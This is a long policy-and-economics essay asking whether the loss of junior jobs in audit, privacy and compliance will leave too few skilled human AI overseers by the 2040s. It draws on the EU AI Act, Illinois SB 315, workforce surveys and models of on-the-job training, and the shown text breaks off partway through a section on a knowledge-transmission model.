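# Can the AI governance workforce of the 2040s be built without the entry-level jobs of the 2020s?

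## The question and the claims it rests on

AI governance is the rules, institutions and practices that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of applying them. Oversight is the part of AI governance in which people check what an AI system or its developer does and can correct or stop it. The governance workforce is everyone whose job is AI oversight or AI rule-making, whether they work for a ministry, a company, an audit firm or a research body. Many of them began in audit, law, compliance, privacy, software testing or policy analysis, which are the field's feeder occupations.

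On the usual account, people who govern AI, such as auditors and compliance lawyers, learn judgement by doing routine work that a senior colleague corrects. They do this work in entry-level jobs, which are open to people with little or no professional experience. AI systems can now do much of this routine work. If employers respond by hiring fewer juniors in the late 2020s, too few people in the 2040s may be able to tell when an AI system has gone wrong.

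### What overseers and their juniors do

At a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loan applications, the AI compliance officer has to establish that the system treats customers fairly and that someone has properly tested the model behind it. Lines of Defence, a blog on careers in financial risk and not a strong source, lists both duties for such a post. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-documented case at IBM, which placed compliance specialists in its business units to help manage the assessments and controls for new AI systems. Many firms have created their AI risk assessment by adding questions about AI to an existing privacy form. A junior working with the compliance officer, with a title like privacy analyst, would typically spend the day on that form, chasing a product team for missing answers, checking that the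 form lists the data the system actually uses, and drafting an assessment for the officer to send back with comments.

A government model evaluator tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits both junior and senior people for this work. According to its advertisement for a team that studies attacks on the most capable systems, the work includes devising new attacks and building the infrastructure that runs evaluations, and the team's technical leads provide mentoring. A junior engineer probably writes a lot of test code, reruns tests that crashed, and spends hours reading transcripts to check whether the automatic scorer got them right. In an advertisement for a security engineer, AISI says it expects applicants to deepen their security expertise on the job.

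An external auditor works for an outside firm and checks whether what a company reports about itself is true. The profession is old in finance but new for AI systems, though *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act and a US risk-management framework include proposals for independent auditing and safety testing. The junior's work is easiest to see in financial audit, where accountants have been describing it for a century. The American Institute of Accountants' *Duties of the Junior Accountant* (1919) has chapters on verifying bank balances and on vouching entries, which means tracing each one to a document that supports it. EY, one of the large accounting firms, describes much the same work for apprentices on its careers site. They look for the client's transactions in bank statements, and a senior and a manager then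 review the work and leave comments. First-year apprentices also take notes in meetings where the client explains its systems, and in their second year they lead those meetings.

### Tacit knowledge and the training bargain

Suppose a junior auditor is reconciling a client's ledger with its bank statements. The ledger records a £40,000 payment on 30 December, but the bank statement shows it on 9 January. She marks it as a timing difference. Her manager reviews the work and asks why this supplier was the only one of sixty to wait ten days for payment, and whether anyone has seen the invoice. The next year she questions a similar entry herself, and after several hundred corrections she notices odd entries before she can explain what is odd about them.

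By then she has tacit knowledge, which is skill that its holder cannot fully put into words and that others acquire by practice or by working alongside the holder. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that people know more than they can articulate. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, applies this point to checking AI output, arguing that anyone can learn to spot a garbled or inconsistent answer, but that spotting a plausible wrong answer takes someone who knows the domain from experience. The World Economic Forum (2026) similarly claims that building a financial model by hand gives a junior analyst a feel for when the model is wrong.

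Employers give beginners low-risk work. Boise State University's *Job Standard for Auditor, Associate* specifies close supervision and assignments that are routine at first and call for limited judgement. A senior manager at the audit firm Blue & Co. told Washington State University that new staff take the easier, low-risk sections for the first year or two and ask a lot of questions.

All that correction takes senior people's time. Under the training bargain, juniors do routine work for low pay and are taught in return. The economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. The firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the salary and leaves something for the firm. Without that income, the firm would have little reason to teach skills that transfer to other employers, since a rival could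 hire the associate away once the training was complete. If software does the auditor's matching in seconds, the client stops paying for her hours, and the manager's comments become a pure expense.

### Five claims

Lovett's paper comes closest to stating the whole worry, though it covers the professions in general and does not discuss AI governance staff. He treats the gap between what people do with AI and what they can do without it as measured, and the decline of whole professions as a prediction. A related economic argument is called the "Missing Junior Loop". The prediction holds for AI oversight only if five claims are true.

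1. Entry-level roles are disappearing. The roles that matter here are mostly those in the feeder occupations, so a fall in junior hiring across the economy settles little by itself. A survey by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, but a smaller team need not be one with fewer juniors. If audit firms and compliance departments go on hiring beginners, no age group will be missing, and a shortage could arise only from what the beginners fail to learn.

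2. People first learn oversight judgement in those roles. Companies now staff AI governance by giving the work to existing employees and then hiring senior managers, often out of privacy, according to Sentinella and colleagues. In other words the field lives on judgement that people formed in other professions. If that judgement turned out to come mostly from mid-career experience, such as running reviews or cleaning up after a failure, employers could lose the junior posts and still produce overseers, as long as people had some way into the middle of the profession.

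3. That judgement takes many years to build. The quantity at issue is the time to competence: how long a newcomer takes before an employer trusts them to do the work without supervision. If it is two years, governments can wait until a shortage shows and then recruit.

4. Nobody can build it later by other means. Brookings proposes training modelled on the medical residency, with skill and not billable hours as its purpose. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI-driven practice on simulated cases to shorten the road to mastery. Lateral entry, where people join in mid-career from another profession, is a further possibility, and the trade body techUK wants certificates that recognise several routes to expertise. Lovett leaves open whether any such arrangement could replace junior employment. If one of them works, the shortage turns into a question of who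 pays. Brookings points out that US taxpayers subsidise residencies in medicine, and would have firms that automate junior roles contribute to a common fund for white-collar ones.

5. The 2040s will still need human overseers. Lovett says outright that he assumes this; if AI becomes fully reliable on its own, the trouble is displaced workers and not missing experts. Catalini and colleagues reject the shortcut of having AI systems check one another, on the ground that systems with the same blind spots will agree on the same errors and so create false confidence. Between those positions lies a future in which better tools let one expert cover what ten used to. Human oversight would remain necessary, and a thin generation might be enough to provide it.

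If each of the five claims has a four in five chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). But the claims are not independent. If AI is good enough to replace junior staff by 2030, that is some evidence that it will be good enough to do the manager's job by 2045. So the more completely entry-level roles disappear, the less certain it is that the 2040s will need human overseers at all. Slow learning and the lack of a substitute probably go together, since a skill that takes fifteen years to learn because the instructive cases are rare is also hard to simulate.

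### The calendar

Someone who starts work at 23 in 2027 will be 36 in 2040 and 45 in 2049. The table compares that person with an older and a younger colleague who also started at 23.

| First hired | Age in 2040 | Years of experience in 2040 | Age in 2049 | Years of experience in 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48 | 25 | 57 | 34 |
| 2027 | 36 | 13 | 45 | 22 |
| 2035 | 28 | 5 | 37 | 14 |

In the extreme case, employers hire no juniors from 2027 to 2034 and start again in 2035. This creates a cohort gap, a shortage of people at one level of experience caused by low hiring years earlier. In 2040 nobody in the profession has between six and thirteen years of experience, the level at which people would run individual reviews. The recruits of 2015 are still there to supervise, but by 2049 they are near retirement, and the gap has moved up to people with fifteen to twenty-two years of experience.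 On this arithmetic, the shortage of senior judgement looks worse in the late 2040s than in 2040.

The harm from the gap depends on the time to competence. If that time is *T* years, a newcomer must start by 2040 − *T* to be ready in 2040. The last useful year of hiring is 2035 if *T* is five and 2030 if it is ten. If *T* is fifteen, it was 2025. Lovett estimates that today's experts reflect hiring and training from five to twenty years ago, so he expects posts cut from 2023 onwards to cause a shortage of experts between 2030 and 2045. Those dates depend on the five-to-twenty-year estimate, for which he offers no measurement.

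### Three changes that look alike

AI could affect the auditor with the bank statements in three ways, which discussions of AI and junior jobs tend to treat as one. Her firm could hire three juniors instead of five. It could still hire five but have software do the matching and send the odd entries straight to the manager, which would remove the instructive part of the juniors' jobs. Or it could hire five who still do the matching but ask an AI assistant about every odd entry and paste in the answer. The manager would then find nothing to correct in their files, and they would learn less.

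A subsidy for junior wages would help with the loss of junior jobs but do little about pasted AI answers. The evidence also comes from different places. Payroll records and hiring figures already show a fall in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Agencies that once stopped hiring juniors can show how a missing cohort later affects an organisation.

Jobs that have lost their instructive tasks are harder to detect, because the headcount stays the same. The World Economic Forum reports that employers are automating starter tasks or giving them to more senior staff. The consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion job advertisements and concluded that entry-level posts survive but increasingly require skills that beginners lack (reported in Fortune, 2026). But advertisements show only what employers want. To find out what new recruits do at work, a researcher would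 need time records, interviews or direct observation.

Payroll data cannot show whether juniors who use AI learn less, as Lovett notes. The right way to measure this is an experiment in which people practise a task with AI and then take a test without it. McKinsey expects that AI could either bring juniors to higher-value work sooner or make them productive without the judgement that comes from doing the underlying work. Experiments can distinguish those outcomes over a short period of practice. Studies of how expertise forms are needed to judge whether a difference persists for thirteen years, and trials of other kinds of training can help show whether people can make up the loss.

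No study appears to have followed AI governance staff from a first job to seniority. Wiese and colleagues, who analysed job advertisements from 2018 to 2023, write of "very little empirical understanding of these professionals", and say it is not known how far skills from privacy, compliance or risk management transfer. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, collected 1,143 American privacy advertisements in the summer of 2025 and found that AI governance duties were spread across existing privacy jobs. Thirty-five per cent of the advertisements asked for four to six years' experience and 29 per cent for one to three, which suggests that beginners do get in, though more openings are for people with longer experience. The data cover only one summer, and the researchers call for a study over time. Lovett puts cohort studies from entry to mid-career first on his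 list of research needs. A study that enrolled people hired in 2027 would reach their thirteenth year of work in 2040. Until then the evidence has to come from other occupations, and its value for AI oversight depends on how closely their work resembles checking an AI system.

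## What AI oversight requires of people: laws, job surveys and forecasts

The EU's AI Act sets out what an overseer must be able to do. It distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it at work. Its rules on human oversight cover high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for recruiting staff. The EU amended the act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text, shows no change to the two main articles on oversight, though the article on staff training is now weaker.

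### Competence in the EU AI Act and in Illinois

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand what the system can do and notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

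A provider could comply with Article 14 even if nobody in the deployer's office is fit to oversee its system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and with the necessary support. Neither article requires a degree, an examination or a set number of years' experience, and deployers remain free to organise their own staff. So a company that cannot find an experienced overseer in 2043 can appoint an inexperienced one and argue that she is competent enough for the job. The shortage would then show up as weaker oversight, which is much harder to count than vacancies.

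Article 4 once required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the staff who operate their systems. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) relaxed this duty because, according to its preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular. Companies must now only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The old wording came closer than anything else in these articles to a legal duty to teach newcomers, though AI literacy was always a modest requirement and the change makes little difference to a senior auditor.

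The act also requires every member state to have at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Under Article 28, the authority must have enough competent staff, with expertise where relevant in information technology, AI and law. The people who assess a body cannot also decide whether to approve it. A government could use that split to train people by having a less experienced assessor prepare the file and a more experienced official make the decision, though the article doesn't require this.

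Most employers do not have to fill these posts yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, to systems that the act lists by their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up governance and certification arrangements. So a person who starts work in 2027 will join just as deployers are first assigning overseers.

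Illinois has created a different kind of demand, for outside auditors. In July 2026 its governor signed Senate Bill 315, which regulates frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of such companies. The requirement applies to large developers, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) defines as those that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Each must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or ninety days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and assesses the company's internal controls. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

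That audit will involve difficult judgements. Before or when they release a new model, developers must publish a summary of the catastrophic risks they have assessed. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Auditors do not have a long record of past cases from which to learn what counts as foreseeable.

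The number of jobs is small, though. If ten companies qualify and each audit takes twenty people all year, Illinois would need two hundred auditors. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which would make them easier to count. The EU's duty on deployers applies to every organisation that uses a high-risk system, so it will involve far more people, most of whom will probably oversee AI alongside another job.

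### Five skills and the junior work behind them

An overseer needs at least five skills to carry out these duties. The table lists each skill with a duty that requires it and a junior task that people in the field describe as a good way to practice it.

| Skill | Duty that calls for it | Junior task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the domain well enough to notice a wrong output | Detect anomalies and interpret output (EU, Article 14) | Matching ledger entries to bank statements |
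| Understanding how AI systems fail | Know the system's limits and resist over-reliance (EU, Article 14) | Reading test transcripts to check an automatic scorer |
| Weighing evidence | Assess a developer's internal controls (Illinois) | Tracing each entry to a document that supports it |
| Applying rules to unclear cases | Decide whether a risk is grave enough to suspend the system (EU, Article 26) | Drafting a privacy or AI risk assessment for a senior to correct |
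| Being willing and able to object | Override or stop the system (EU, Article 14) | Pressing a client or product team for missing answers |

The claim that junior tasks build domain knowledge rests mainly on Lovett's argument that only experience lets a person spot a plausible wrong answer, and on what audit firms report about their trainees. Neither compares juniors who did the matching with juniors who skipped it. The domain also matters, because an auditor who can spot a bad invoice has no special ability to see that recruitment software is marking down good nurses. A hospital using such software would be better served by an overseer who has hired nurses for years, and that person may never have worked in audit, privacy or compliance. The future supply of overseers therefore depends partly on junior jobs across the whole economy.

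Knowledge of how AI systems fail is much newer, and people seem able to pick it up in mid-career. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* predicts more demand for red teaming, in which staff attack their own system to find its weaknesses. At TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, any employee can join a "Purple Team" that attacks the company's AI tools and works out defences before release. Members get practice without holding a junior testing post, though nobody has published a test of what they learn. This knowledge also goes out of date, since the failures a 23-year-old learns about in 2027 may have little to do with the systems of 2043. A break in junior hiring would probably damage this skill the least of the five.

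Accountants have the longest record of teaching people to weigh evidence, and the 1919 manual for junior accountants already explained how to trace an entry to its source. That long record is weak evidence that the training works, because audit firms needed the entries checked and would have given juniors the job whether or not it taught them anything. The task also differs from AI oversight. A junior can check whether an invoice exists, but to judge a developer's claim that its safety tests would have caught a dangerous ability, she has to consider how the developer chose the tests. Working with invoices can teach her to ask for the document. To learn what a good document looks like in AI safety, she needs to see AI safety cases, preferably including some bad ones.

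The rules quickly become unclear in this work. Suppose recruitment software ranks older applicants too low for two weeks before anyone notices. Under the AI Act, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights is a serious incident, and a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Someone has to decide whether two weeks of bad rankings is such a breach. People usually learn to make these decisions by drafting assessments that are sent back to them for correction.

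There may soon be less drafting to do, even where AI replaces no one. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire for these assessments, including an automated tool, and since the amendments deployers may copy in the relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment. These measures save deployers work, but they also remove some of the practice juniors would have had in writing paragraphs badly and then rewriting them.

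The willingness to object has the weakest connection to any junior task. A trainee who spends three years having her work corrected may learn to raise doubts, or she may learn that the senior person is usually right. Overseers also need authority, which is why Article 26 mentions it as well as competence. In the survey for the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 35 per cent of respondents listed a lack of senior representation among the obstacles to AI governance, and 44 per cent said that the absence of a clear mandate made AI governance hard to report on. An overseer in one of those organisations might see an error and be unable to stop it. Illinois has tried to address this through SB 315, which, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), sets up confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. These protections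 work equally well for new and experienced employees.

### Where AI governance staff come from

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* is the most complete survey of the field. It comes from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries responded in spring 2024, and seven companies supplied case studies. About two-thirds of the respondents' organisations were headquartered in North America. The survey probably overstates how much AI governance belongs to privacy departments, because the IAPP is a privacy association.

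Subject to that caution, privacy teams led AI governance in 22 per cent of organisations, and legal and compliance teams in another 22 per cent. IT led it in 17 per cent, data governance in 10, ethics and compliance in 6 and security in 5. Very few organisations had a separate department for it.

In the case studies, Mastercard's privacy and data strategy teams worked together on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, for almost five years before the company merged them into a single AI governance programme in 2022. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department was the first to see, in 2018, that more advanced analytics could cause legal problems. Randstad freed existing employees to work on AI governance and later hired people with particular skills. IBM gave the job to its privacy office, then renamed it. Kroll, a risk consultancy, added forensic examiners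 and security testers to its lawyers. None of these four companies describes starting with new graduates.

The staffing figures fit the same pattern. Only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no more people for AI governance in the following year, and the average expected need was 9.8. Yet according to the report's one-page summary, only 8 per cent of organisations were recruiting AI governance professionals. Both figures can be true because the question was how many people the organisation would have to task with the work, and an employer can do that by giving a privacy lawyer a second responsibility. Recruitment was more common where product development led AI governance (36 per cent) or ethics and compliance did (21 per cent) than where privacy or legal departments did (8 per cent each), perhaps because those departments already had suitable people. Among organisations with AI governance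 budgets above $5 million, 38 per cent were recruiting, against 6 per cent of those with less than $100,000.

In the report's summary, 23.5 per cent of respondents call finding qualified AI professionals a challenge, but in its chart of obstacles to AI governance the share is 31 per cent. The two figures probably count different groups. The chart may cover only the 77 per cent of organisations that were working on AI governance, while the summary covers everyone. That would explain the gap, because 31 per cent of 77 per cent is about 24 per cent.

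Both figures are shares of respondents who chose an answer about "AI professionals", which could as easily mean engineers as overseers. They don't measure a shortage of overseers or count unfilled posts. Respondents chose several other obstacles more often. Forty-nine per cent cited a poor understanding of AI and the same share a poor understanding of the compliance rules, while 13 per cent cited missing training or certification.

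The report's recommendation that privacy or ethics departments lead AI governance, rather than audit or IT, is doubtful. It is based on their organisations' greater confidence of complying with the AI Act. Sixty-seven per cent were confident where privacy led, against 52 per cent overall, while 38 per cent of respondents in audit and internal control were not confident at all. But auditors look for failures as part of their job. They may be less confident because they lead weaker programmes or because they have looked more closely, and a survey of confidence cannot show which. If they have looked more closely, losing audit jobs would harm AI governance more than losing any other feeder occupation.

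A year later, the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries. Median pay was $151,800 for people who worked only in AI governance, $123,000 for those who worked only in privacy and $169,700 for those who did both. These are not entry-level salaries, and the higher pay for doing both is what one would expect if experienced privacy staff were taking on AI as a second field. This evidence is indirect at best, and at least 77 per cent of respondents held an IAPP certificate; people who pay for certificates may earn more than their colleagues. The closest figures on experience itself are still from Yener and colleagues, who found that employers advertising privacy jobs most often asked for four to six years.

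AI governance therefore recruits largely from other fields, so its supply of people depends less on how many graduates AI companies and regulators hire than on how many privacy teams, law firms, audit firms and compliance departments hire. If people typically move into AI governance after five years in privacy, a junior whom a privacy team doesn't hire in 2027 will be missing from AI governance in 2032, and surveys of AI governance alone won't show the loss until then. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a bank can meet its duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the internal governance rules that financial services law already imposes on it. Its overseers in 2040 will therefore tend to be the people its risk and compliance departments hired around 2030.

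Because AI governance recruits from several fields, a fall in legal hiring may not matter if compliance teams keep growing. It will matter if AI can do the junior work in all of these fields at about the same time. Each field also needs its own senior people, and a law firm short of partners in 2040 will pay to keep the lawyers whom AI governance employers would like to recruit.

### Whether the 2040s will need human overseers

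Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but this is a company's goal for its own product and should not count as an independent prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. Going from one day to a working year of about 250 days takes about eight doublings, so on that trend a system that completes day-long tasks half the time would complete year-long tasks half the time about three years later. A 50% success rate is too low for an audit, but if the trend holds, AI could do much of the manager's job as well as the junior's by the early 2030s.

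*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports later dates from a panel of experts. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though medians do not strictly combine that way.

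The institute's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. These include auditing and compliance, but also hundreds of others, so AI could overtake nearly all auditors in 2038 and still not meet the definition because it lagged in some unrelated job. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. For both reasons, AI will probably be able to check AI better than most people can before 2050.

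If that moment comes in the 2030s, there will be a strong case for handing most of the checking to software. Software can read every transcript, whereas a person reads only a sample and can get bored. IBM already describes automation as crucial for large-scale red teaming, although it insists that human oversight remains essential.

One person could supervise an enormous amount of automated work by checking a random sample of it. Suppose checking software has cleared a large batch of loan decisions, and an expert re-examines *n* of them at random. Let *p* be the share of cleared decisions that are wrong, and *d* the chance that she recognises a wrong one when she sees it. The chance that she finds no errors is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. If she finds none, she can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below about 3/(*nd*). If she re-examines 300 decisions and would recognise every error (*d* = 1), that limit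 is 1 per cent, whether the batch held ten thousand decisions or ten million.

The result depends heavily on *d*. An expert who recognises only one wrong decision in five needs 1,500 files for the same assurance, and she won't know she needs that many unless she knows how often she misses errors. Random sampling is also impractical for rare disasters, because even an expert who recognises every error must read 300,000 files to show that an error happens less than once in 100,000 cases. She would do better to check the cases where errors seem most likely, but choosing them takes the judgement that is supposed to be running short. On this reasoning, the 2040s might need far fewer overseers than today's methods would require, but each of them would have to be very good.

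The value of *d* also varies with the kind of error. Catalini and colleagues object to AI checking AI because systems with the same blind spots approve the same mistakes, and the objection applies to people as well. When a high-risk biometric system identifies someone, for example by matching a face, Article 14 forbids the deployer to act until two people have separately confirmed the match. If each person misses a fifth of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss 4 per cent. If they learned the job from the same software and struggle with the same faces, that figure could be as high as 20 per cent, the same as for one person checking alone. People who have only ever checked files with an AI assistant may therefore provide a less independent check than they appear to.

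The remaining argument for human overseers is legal responsibility. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act refer to "natural persons", so under the current text a company cannot appoint software as the overseer. But the current text is a limited guide to the 2040s. Legislators had softened the act's training duty by July 2026, less than two years after it entered into force in August 2024. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under the law. The amended act also requires the Commission to identify, by August 2027, products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The Commission may limit several requirements for those products, including Article 14.

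Even if the law's wording doesn't change, an employer in 2045 could appoint one person to approve whatever the checking software recommends. Whether that would break the law depends on how a court interprets "necessary competence", and the court might need expert advice.

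## Economic models of how junior work produces senior judgement

Privacy teams, audit firms and the other employers that supply AI governance staff have to be willing to train beginners. Economists have long asked why a firm would train someone who can then leave for a competitor, and several have recently added AI to the question. Their models derive results from stated assumptions and use no data on AI governance staff. Most of the numbers in the worked examples below are invented to show the mechanism.

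### Why firms teach people who can leave

Suppose an audit firm spends £30,000 teaching a junior to test a client's AI system. Any audit firm could use that skill, so economists call this general training. A rival that spent nothing on training her can then offer a salary that reflects her new value. Her employer must match the offer or lose her, and either way it doesn't recover the £30,000. The economist Gary Becker therefore concluded in the 1960s that firms will not pay for general training.

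Becker expected training to continue because the junior gains from the skill and so has a reason to pay for it herself, for example by accepting a lower wage while she learns. But she may not be able to pay enough. Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, point out that she cannot borrow against her knowledge because a bank cannot repossess it, so a beginner without savings can offer only her work. The training bargain solves Becker's problem by letting her exchange that work for training. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, find that under the contract that is best for the firm, she works inefficiently hard for low or no wages. Some of her tasks may not draw on her knowledge.

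Some firms do pay for general training, which other economists explain by imperfect competition for workers. If rivals cannot see what a junior has learned, her employer can keep her without raising her pay by the full value of the skill. The certificates that techUK wants would make her skills easier for rivals to see, which would help her change jobs but weaken her employer's reason to train her.

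### How much routine work the bargain can lose

Garicano and Rayo modelled the bargain between expert and novice in detail before they added AI. In their model, the expert has a stock of general knowledge and can pass it on at any speed. The novice starts with no knowledge and no cash, and she can leave at any time with whatever she has learned. Neither side can make a binding promise.

A simplified version of the model shows how the firm sets the pace of training. Suppose a fully trained auditor produces £100,000 of work a year, and the firm and the junior both discount the future at 10 per cent a year. The firm first teaches the junior something for free, because she cannot pay yet. She then gives the firm everything she produces in return for further teaching. She will stay only if finishing her training is worth at least as much to her as leaving today.

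If she has *T* years of training left, finishing is worth as much to her as producing £100,000 × e^(−0.1*T*) per year, starting now. If the firm teaches her enough to produce more than that, she will leave. This limit rises by 10 per cent a year as she nears the end of her training, and the firm teaches her just fast enough to keep her output at the limit.

The firm also chooses how long the arrangement lasts. A longer one brings in more years of cheap labour, but the junior has to start with less knowledge and so produces less. In present value the firm receives *T* × £100,000 × e^(−0.1*T*), where *T* is the length in years and e is Euler's number, about 2.72. This is highest when *T* is ten years. The junior then starts with enough knowledge to produce £100,000 divided by e, or about £36,800 a year. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule" in *Relational knowledge transfers*.

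In the model, the expert could teach the junior everything on the first day, and she spreads the teaching over ten years only so that the junior stays long enough to pay for it. The ten years have nothing to do with how hard auditing is to learn. If real firms behave this way, people become competent sooner than the time it takes to make partner suggests. That would be reassuring for the 2040s, because a government in a hurry could train people faster than audit firms do.

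In *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), AI takes over the simplest work, so a junior who knows less than the AI produces nothing the firm can sell. The model's central quantity is the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. When the ratio is above e, training is at least as profitable for the firm as before AI.

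If the ratio is 4 and a graduate produces £100,000, a novice who can just beat the AI produces £25,000. Even without AI, the firm would have started its junior at an output of £36,800, so the AI takes over only work below the junior's starting level. Training still lasts ten years. If AI has also made the graduate more productive, the firm earns more from training than it used to.

At a ratio of 2, the novice must produce £50,000 to beat the AI, so starting her at £36,800 would be pointless. The firm has to give her, for free, enough knowledge to produce £50,000, which leaves it less knowledge to sell. Her output then grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles after 6.9 years, when the training ends. The table also includes a ratio of 1.2, at which the AI is nearly as good as the graduate.

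| Expertise leverage ratio | Junior's yearly output at the start | Years of training | Present value of what the firm receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £36,800 | 10 | £368,000 |
| 2 | £50,000 | 6.9 | £347,000 |
| 1.2 | £83,300 | 1.8 | £152,000 |

The firm loses only about 6 per cent when the ratio is 2, so a ratio below e puts training at risk without necessarily ending it. The firm may even be better off than it was before AI. If a graduate produced £90,000 then, training her brought in £331,000, compared with £347,000 now. The danger grows as the ratio approaches 1. A firm that spends £200,000 on recruiting and supervising each junior would still train people at a ratio of 2 but would stop at 1.2. In his slides for a talk, *AI and the Future of Talent*, Garicano (2025) similarly links the risk of collapse to high onboarding costs.

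Anyone applying the rule should check which ratio they are using. *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kim, 2026), an article based on Garicano and Rayo's research, compares the graduate's output with what AI produces alone, as did an earlier abstract by Garicano and Rayo. The new ratio compares the graduate's output with what the novice produces using AI, so the two ratios differ if AI helps the novice. Suppose AI alone produces £25,000 of work, the novice who just outperforms it produces £40,000 with its help, and the graduate produces £100,000. The old ratio is 4, well above e (about 2.72), but the new one is 2.5, which is below e.

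Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for auditors or compliance staff, and it would be harder to measure for AI oversight than for contract review. If an auditor stops a developer from releasing a dangerous model, most of the benefit goes to people who never paid the auditor, and her firm will count only the fee. Laws that require audits, as in Illinois, support that fee, but a developer may still choose the cheapest auditor who satisfies the law.

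The result depends mainly on the assumptions that the novice can pay only through her work and that the expert can teach at any speed. The first assumption is false for some people. Kim mentions contracts under which trainees would repay the firm by accepting lower pay for longer, as well as public grants and loans. If a trainee could make a binding promise to repay, the firm would have no reason to drag out her training.

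The assumption about speed is a bigger problem for AI oversight. In this model, the profession gets fully trained people three years earlier when the ratio falls from 4 to 2. But if an auditor needs to see several hundred unusual entries before she can recognise one, her firm cannot give her half of that experience on her first day. The firm would then have to pay for a long period in which she produces less than the AI, and it might stop training people at a ratio well above the one in the simple model.

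Kim also reports Rayo's proposal that universities should train graduates until they add more than AI alone. This would spare firms the cost of the early training, but it would not restore the profit on the later training, because a graduate who arrives already producing £50,000 has as much training left to buy as one whom the firm brought to that level for free.

### The same number of juniors with worse teachers

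Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that the next generation can end up less skilled even if no junior job disappears, because juniors could keep their jobs and still get practice but learn from less capable people.

In his model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices start out alike, while experts differ in skill. Each novice works for one expert and finishes with exactly that expert's skill. Machines can do some of the routine work, and novices do the rest. An expert needs several novices to produce anything.

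In a small example of the mechanism, three audit partners have skill scores of 10 (Khan), 6 (Reid) and 2 (Moss), and their city has twelve juniors. An audit needs six juniors, so Khan and Reid hire six each. Moss hires none, because he would lose money at the going wage. When the juniors become partners, their average skill is 8.

Now software takes over a third of the junior work, so an audit needs only four juniors. Khan and Reid each let two go. These four will work for a wage that Moss can afford, so he starts doing audits too. All twelve juniors still have jobs, and the city completes three audits instead of two. But four of the twelve now learn from Khan, four from Reid and four from Moss, and their average skill as partners will be 6.

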